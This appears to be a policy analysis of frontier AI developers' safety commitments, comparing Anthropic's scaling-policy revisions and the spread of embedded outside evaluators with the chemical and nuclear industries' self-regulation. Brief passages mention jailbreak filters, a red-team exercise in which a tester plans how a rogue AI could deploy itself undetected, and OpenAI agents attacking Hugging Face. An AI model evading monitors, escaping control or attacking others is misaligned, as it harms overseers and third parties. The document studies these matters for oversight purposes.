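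The new policy also contains something like a competitor clause in reverse, in which rivals' stronger safeguards can lead Anthropic to strengthen its own. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all rivals with the most capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it can. If it has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong safety case. If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

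Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the effect as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. For future dangers, it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead. Unless it has a clear lead, it will therefore adopt the most demanding safeguards only if every relevant rival does. If all developers took that position, each might be willing to adopt the safeguards but wait for the others to go first.

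Later revisions have both strengthened and weakened Anthropic's commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust demand outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change inside Anthropic since February 2025. In its defence, he argues first that a pause does little good if rivals don't match it, because the paused company falls behind while others with weaker safeguards carry on. He thinks a pause could alarm governments into acting only if the company could show that its models were dangerous. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons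 was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company pausing on such inconclusive evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also argues that unreachable targets distort risk assessment. The old policy implied that Anthropic's next safeguards would have to withstand state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought its models might well cross the thresholds that required this within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been calling for a step that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he felt enormous pressure to find that its models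 were below the thresholds. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals work better, just as a runner trying for a personal best may go faster than one trying for a world record.

Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual restraint to a race, because a company that expects to gain from the race doesn't have that preference.

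If all of this is right, Anthropic had promised a pause that it shouldn't carry out, and it was better to say so early than to abandon the promise at the last moment. Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he objects to committing to one in advance.

The argument about distorted assessments is the strongest, but it supports more than one remedy. Any serious consequence, including a regulator's fine, gives a company a reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. Anthropic could have reduced this pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, though Karnofsky points out that few organisations are both qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

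The claim about opportunistic rivals has held up less well since February, at least for OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might meet its own framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It briefly paused Astra's training, and Altman later endorsed a slower pace. But these were small sacrifices, and they don't show how OpenAI would respond if Anthropic stopped for a year. Karnofsky also didn't name the companies he had in mind.

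### Retreat and lost credibility

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would take the rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises, particularly about pausing, without adding anything like Risk Reports. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy. Even if he is right, the old promise may have had some effect, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards could have embarrassed Anthropic in front of recruits, journalists and legislators who believed the promise. Williams and Freund also doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would attract as much attention as a pause.

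A second objection is that revising one promise makes a company's next promise less persuasive. In the stag hunt between A and B, B should match A's commitment only if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to keep it. If B's estimate falls from 60% to 40% after A abandons an earlier promise, B stops matching, even if A fully intends to keep the new one. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe the pause was binding. The Pentagon's ultimatum in the same week also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the revision was a considered decision or a concession, even though Karnofsky had been working on the revision for a year.

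Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add new measures. They prefer the third because the second would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. But they also point out that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation that would solve it. Amodei's two essays in the autumn partly met that criticism.

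### What rivals did next

If rivals had followed Anthropic's retreat, their next frameworks should have been weaker. The three leading examples don't fit that prediction well.

In April 2026, Meta published its second framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta changed its test for a dangerous model from whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. This makes it harder for Meta to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers the framework covers.

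Google DeepMind published its revision on 17 April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, calls it a meaningful improvement. The company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse and added earlier thresholds so that it starts managing some risks before they become severe. It also kept language that lets it take rivals' weaker safeguards into account.

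OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, so that framework's competitor clause still applies. In May the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet American and European legal requirements, but it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Karnofsky had hoped that rivals would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps and then compete over their quality. There is little evidence so far that this is happening. The GovAI researcher noted that Google DeepMind had no equivalent of Risk Reports and suggested that it adopt them. Meta has come closest. It promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, explaining the risks and why it released the model, and to give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But reports tied to releases resemble system cards more than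 Anthropic's regular reviews of all its models, and California already requires developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks. None of the three companies appears to have copied the Roadmap.

The feared cascade hadn't appeared in these documents by the summer of 2026. One reason may be that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so it didn't leave the norm as completely as A does in the threshold model. Another may be that new laws were pushing companies to tighten their written frameworks. Rivals could also have become less willing to pause even though their written policies stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute gave several companies lower grades that July, but the grades don't show whether Anthropic's decision contributed.

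### Erosion without a rival

A developer can also become less careful without a competitor doing anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in the space shuttle program. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers hadn't expected hot gas to damage them. They found damage after the second flight, in 1981, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the problem and classified it as an acceptable risk. Damage on later flights then seemed normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

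Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard they depart from next time. She found that the managers had followed their procedures and hadn't knowingly broken the rules. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before.

The same process can happen at AI developers whenever they judge a new model mainly against their last one. If each model is 10% riskier than its predecessor, each step may look small, but the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

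Anthropic's record contains two possible examples. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one set of safety tests three days past the three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026), the company's page of policy updates, records that it judged the danger minimal and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that it was applying that standard for the first time. It said it had narrowed the standard because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, not from employees stealing the model.

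Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed both changes, which makes it easier for outsiders to object. A developer may have learned that a rule was badly designed. But the shuttle engineers also documented their decisions and had technical reasons for them. Anthropic did not mention a competitor in either explanation, so an agreement among rivals would not necessarily have prevented either change.

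Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions to safety policies only on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Normalisation of deviance is a reason to keep some of that presumption, because a series of changes can each look sensible and still leave a developer far from its original policy. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each new policy with the first version as well as with the one it replaces.

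## Why some adopted norms change practice and others stay on paper

Comparing a safety policy with its first version shows how the wording has changed, but not whether the company follows it. A developer could leave its promises unchanged for years without carrying out any of them. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation formally adopts a policy but doesn't change its practice.

The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that schools, hospitals and companies adopt many rules and departments because other people consider them proper. Adopting them brings trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they work. But following general rules strictly often gets in the way of particular jobs, so organisations let the actual work differ from the rules. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't check it closely.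 They also keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and make inspections a formality. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees often go along with this by taking credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to decouple their formal policies from their practice where results are hard to judge. They also expect organisations in the same field to have similar policies but different practices. Results are hard to judge in AI safety because tests often fail to show whether a model is dangerous.

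### Four explanations for a broken promise

If a developer promises outside testers a month with every new model but they get only a week, at least four things could have happened.

| Explanation | What happened inside the company |
|---|---|
| Decoupling | The policy team wrote the promise, the release team never planned around it, and nobody checked |
| Bad faith | Executives never meant to keep the promise and published it to win customers |
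| Failure to deliver | Staff scheduled the full month, but a technical fault locked the testers out for three weeks |
| Honest revision | The company announced before the release that a week was enough, and explained why |

Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan describe the good faith of people in decoupled organisations as "in no way fraudulent", because employees may sincerely believe in the policy and work hard to keep things running smoothly. One reason decoupling can last so long is that executives who assume their colleagues are carrying out a promise have no reason to check, whereas executives who knew it was false might worry about exposure.

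When a company revises a safety promise, it can be hard to tell whether it ever meant to keep it. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause near danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". A company that openly changes a promise isn't pretending to follow it. But if it changes every promise shortly before having to keep it, its reputation benefits in the meantime just as much as if it had never meant to comply.

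### What companies disclosed about their White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It covers the eight voluntary pledges that seven companies made in July 2023, eight more companies made in September 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. The study splits these pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from their own wording. The pledge to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company secures the weights against attack, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

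Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Scores also varied widely from pledge to pledge:

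| Pledge | Average score | Companies with 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | 17% | 11 |
| Encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities | 34% | 8 |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |

A company with a low score may have acted without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report things publicly, and a company may have good reason to hide how it guards its weights. Silence is stronger evidence of inaction when a company would gain more by disclosing what it does. Suppose that half of all companies protect their weights well, and that 30% of those say so. A silent company then still has a 41% chance of protecting them well. Now suppose that half of all companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their models, and that 95% of those advertise it, because nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of. A silent company then has only a 5% chance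 of offering one. The 34% for vulnerability reporting is therefore more worrying than a simple comparison with the 17% for security suggests.

High scores can mislead too. Many companies got full marks for labelling audio and images because they make no models that produce either. All 16 earned a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, since they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to share non-public information with the government. A company that joined a forum and shared nothing would be a good example of decoupling, but it would still get full marks on that question.

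The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and companies may have promised what they already did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, a gap that Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the pledges fitting the first group's business practices better. The White House set up no way to monitor the pledges. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that companies had assembled the "trappings" of responsible development with little follow-through. Even when a company claimed to have tested its models thoroughly, he said, outsiders didn't know what it had tested for or found.

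### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to publish a framework and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Several signatories still had no framework in late 2025, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

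Publishing a document wasn't always enough to satisfy reviewers. In February 2025, days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to meet every part of the promise. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published its framework two weeks earlier.

Checking whether developers follow their frameworks is harder than checking whether they have one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because companies publish little and no standard audit exists. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades the text of the policies, not the developers' conduct. So nobody knows how common it is for developers to adopt a framework without following it.

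The Midas Project tracks apparent violations. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* summarises the group's finding that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. It adds that the companies write the standards they grade themselves against. This record probably overrepresents failures, because a broken promise can become news, while a promise that changes how engineers work usually leaves no public trace.

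### A promise that changed the work

For that reason, the best evidence of a commitment changing practice comes from inside a company. Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He believes the policy made Claude harder to jailbreak (trick with prompts into giving help it should refuse), at least for people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons.

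The policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks once Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from a model was low. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that blocks jailbreaks, largely because of this requirement. Engineers then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap and fast to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who should be exempt. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters.

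These people reported to different managers and had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared company goal, only some of them would have taken the work seriously, and protection would have been weak because so many things had to go right. In an example with invented numbers, if six teams each do their part with probability 0.8, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Raising each team's probability to 0.97 raises that chance to about 83%.

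Anthropic also had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who met regularly with the departments involved and took part in decisions that might weaken the protections. When the company introduced the protections in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky has since seen colleagues hesitate over a change because they would have to explain it in the next update to that report. The decoupled organisations that Meyer and Rowan describe lack both someone who checks the work and a record that makes it awkward to depart from the rules.

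Karnofsky helped devise such policies, so he has an incentive to believe they work. But he also lists the policy's failures and says he is unsure whether resisting these jailbreaks was worth all the effort. A company trying to advertise its policy would probably have left out these admissions.

#### A less successful promise on security

The same policy committed Anthropic to better security, and Karnofsky has mixed views of how that went. The company hired and built more quickly, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated on a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits work because model weight files are very large. If the weights took up two terabytes and a thief could send out only one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

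Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Anthropic settled the question in May 2025 by narrowing the standard.

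Wang and colleagues' scores could not have revealed this confusion. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies to earn the point for an insider-threat programme, because it had said that its security standard included one. The policy plainly affected what the security staff did, so this wasn't decoupling, but it may have led them to do the wrong things first.

#### Ambitious but achievable targets

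Karnofsky attributes the difference to how hard the targets were. Strong resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious but turned out to be achievable. The security standard was either easy to meet or out of reach, depending on how people read it. The next level up implied stopping state-backed thieves. Staff saw a choice between desperate measures that would probably fail and ordinary gradual improvement, and they lost their sense of urgency.

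This explanation fits all three cases, but so do others. Outsiders can try to jailbreak a released model and publish the result, so Anthropic risked embarrassment if its filters failed. Hardly anyone outside the company can test its internal security. The jailbreak goal was also clearer, and staff needed to meet it for a model they were about to release. Three goals at one company are too few to separate the effects of difficulty, visibility, clarity and urgency.

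A company that sets its own targets can also largely decide what counts as "achievable." Karnofsky did not know that the jailbreak goal was achievable until Anthropic had achieved it. A developer that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can call it unachievable, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise. Rivals could help by reaching a target that the developer had called impossible.

Karnofsky admits that policies like Anthropic's depend mostly on having some employees who take them seriously. This limits how far other developers can reproduce Anthropic's success by imitation, because they can quickly copy the policy's text but not the official who chases other departments or the engineers who care about the result.

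### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Older industries offer better evidence about companies that sign up without much conviction. The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989, after it had lost the public's confidence. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and polls showed that most people blamed the whole industry rather than individual companies.

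Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to join. The programme set out ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no required results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but through the 1990s it never did.

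King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. They used data on toxic chemical releases, which the US government had required factories to report since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities over ten years, from before and after the programme began. About 1,500 companies owned these facilities, and 130 of those companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990.

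A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. A facility's total emissions in a year were

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ,

where *e* is the number of pounds released of each chemical and *w* is its weight. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that figure.

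The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their branch. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members reduced their emissions, measured against those of comparable companies, more slowly than non-members did. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members did not.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that membership brought no benefit. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, or made the easy improvements earlier. The study measured routine emissions, so Responsible Care could have reduced accidents without King and Lenox detecting it.

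Their explanation is that a dirty company could join the programme, look the same as a clean one and face less pressure to improve. This can happen through adverse selection, in which the worst performers have the most to gain from membership, and through moral hazard, in which members make less effort after joining. If so, a formal commitment can be worse than none, because it makes careless companies harder to identify.

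By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report according to which the research contributed directly to the reform. The findings from the 1990s therefore describe Responsible Care before these changes, when it had no sanctions.

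### The nuclear industry's INPO

The owners of American nuclear plants faced a similar loss of trust after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the classic account of how INPO helped transform the industry. The title refers to the risk the owners shared, that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

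The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) reported that INPO by then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors, a third on long loan from the industry and a third borrowed from other companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and one or two more writing and reviewing their findings. INPO discouraged checklists, which would have encouraged plants to tick boxes.

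Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every autumn INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operating companies and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, though INPO had given none since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the sites with a 1.

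Grades also affected premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer, which the plant owners run jointly, could see the grades and charged the best sites less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that buying the insurer's policy requires INPO membership. According to the commission, a company could in theory satisfy the insurer by arranging equivalent oversight, but none had ever tried. Insurance alone was not enough, since a different insurer already covered operators' liability to the public before the Three Mile Island accident.

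INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can close them. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems. From 1984, INPO's inspectors complained repeatedly about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they had reported employees asleep on the job. The owner did too little, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

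In the 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, but by 2010 the average was zero. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from INPO's own chief executive, Jim Ellis, who gave them to the oil-spill commission, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because there were no plants outside it for comparison and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned the rigour of some inspections and whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

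People disagree about what made INPO effective. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits active chief executives and frank, private peer reviews rather than federal power, fines or public shame. King and Lenox give more weight to the sanctions behind INPO. Both could be right, since executives may have taken peer criticism more seriously knowing the NRC might hear of it. INPO criticized Peach Bottom's owner for years, but the plant closed only after a government order.

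### Which conditions AI developers meet

Four differences might explain why INPO worked better than Responsible Care, and AI developers share INPO's advantages only in part.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can see whether a member complies | Hardly, as members assessed themselves | Yes, through inspections by peers | For released models, partly; for internal security, hardly |
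| Failing brings a penalty | Not in practice | Higher premiums, embarrassment before peers, sometimes closure | Bad publicity, and legal penalties in some places |
| One member's accident harms the rest | Yes, mainly their reputation | Yes, possibly their survival | Yes, but rivals may also gain |
| A public authority stands behind the programme | No | Yes, the NRC | Partly, in California and the EU |

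Two cases can't show which condition matters most. INPO met all four, but it also had far fewer members than the chemical association, which had about 180, and regulation limited competition between its members. Both industries suffered from their members' accidents, so shared damage can't be enough by itself to change practice. King and Lenox point out that the chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which an association can do by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

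AI developers have a weaker form of this shared interest. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for rules that would bind every leading company, including his own. A serious accident at one developer would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But customers who stop trusting one developer's model can switch to another's within days, so a developer can also gain customers from a rival's accident.

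Compliance is easiest to observe for practices like jailbreak resistance, which outsiders can test on a released model. It is hardest to observe for the protection of weights, where compliance with the White House pledges scored worst and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the goal. INPO's example suggests that compliance need not be public. The public never saw its grades, but rival executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the NRC did, and they could act on them. A developer could likewise show its security arrangements to a few trusted inspectors without revealing them to potential thieves.

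Developers are starting to face penalties for breaking their own safety rules. California requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, which gives the state a reason to care whether they follow them in practice. However, a developer that may be penalized for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. Nuclear plant owners helped develop INPO's inspection criteria, according to a document published by the NRC, but they all committed to the same set, so no owner could write vaguer rules for its own plants. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could set common rules for AI developers in the same way, but without government oversight it would start with no equivalent of the NRC behind it.

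These conditions matter most for reluctant companies. Anthropic strengthened its filters without a regulator or insurer forcing it to, because it had staff who wanted the policy to work. A developer without such staff could publish the same policy and change nothing, as some of Responsible Care's members may have done, and only an inspection would reveal that nothing had changed.

AI developers would find INPO's kind of inspection hard to copy, though. Nuclear plants use a few well-known designs, so an engineer from another company learns little that is secret. An Anthropic researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would see the methods behind its next model, and antitrust lawyers would worry about what the two companies discussed. Independent evaluators avoid much of this difficulty, but using them means losing the close knowledge of another company's work that INPO's borrowed inspectors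 take back to their own employers.

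## How the promise to admit outside evaluators spread in 2026

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, are AI developers' closest equivalent to INPO's inspectors. In 2026 the practice went through every level of adoption within ten months. Evaluators tried it at Anthropic and OpenAI, the heads of both companies publicly promised it, six companies signed a weaker version of the promise at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed on detailed terms with evaluators.

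### Trials before the promise

Evaluators worked inside AI developers well before any chief executive promised to admit them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of misalignment in the AI agents they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. As part of the same research, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the tester had to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue AI deployment" without getting caught.

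OpenAI held its own trial that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, the broadcaster CNA reports. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises. The researchers found flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed, though METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

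The public learned little from the trial. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose those redactions on their own. They said they hadn't intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*.

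METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had only two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

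METR's expertise was probably the main reason developers let outside evaluators in. Joining the first exercise together may also have helped the four rivals agree, since none of them was the only company under inspection. Anthropic's pledge and the White House accord can't explain the access, because both came later.

### What Anthropic's pledge added

By 12 September, OpenAI had already carried out a limited version of what Amodei proposed. But METR and Redwood didn't publish their account of the trial until October, so few people knew about it before then and it couldn't create much of an expectation among rivals. The trial was also temporary, whereas Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access".

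Amodei also wanted evaluators to do more than they had in the trial, where they examined one internal monitoring system. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. An evaluator might discover, for example, that a company had promised to test every model before using it internally but had skipped the test in March.

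When Altman answered "We will do the same", he accepted a rival's standard of "employee-like access", and critics have since used it to judge OpenAI.

His answer is strong evidence of influence because it came the same day and referred directly to Anthropic's promise. The summer trial suggests that OpenAI would have admitted more evaluators anyway, but probably on its own terms and without such a broad public promise. Anthropic's promise therefore mainly affected how much OpenAI promised. Matching it was also easy then, because neither company had decided what an evaluator could see or publish.

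### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump met nearly two dozen technology executives over lunch, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Their companies are supposed to have four layers of control:

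1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole system.

The third layer resembles Anthropic's pledge but is much weaker. The outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and the board committee receives the reports, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four layers includes employee-like access, a long stay or a public report. A company could comply by paying an accounting firm to inspect its controls for two weeks and report privately to the board.

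The companies probably influenced the government more than it influenced them. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. Officials had been suspicious of the leading evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally want slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". It seems unlikely that this administration would have chosen external evaluators if the industry hadn't been asking for them.

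Voters also gave the president a reason to act before the November elections. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten said they preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. This explains why Trump wanted some agreement on safety, but not why the agreement included outside evaluators.

The Accord has no legal force, although Eastland quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, so a company that ignored them might invite stricter rules. A company might therefore admit an evaluator to avoid legislation, as well as to follow Anthropic's example or the president's request.

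### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. But METR was the first to receive employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

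Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic announced the system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

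The evaluators probably did most to secure these terms. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open during them.

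Amodei's pledge had strengthened METR's position, because if METR had withdrawn in October, Anthropic would have had to explain why its most prominent safety promise of the year had failed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them under control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

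| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People inside | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned in 2027 |
| Access | For METR, internal systems roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data and records agreed in advance for each assessor |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | From Apollo, information that is technically hard to share, risky for security or protected as intellectual property |
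| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved, and can ask for others |
| Right to publish | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
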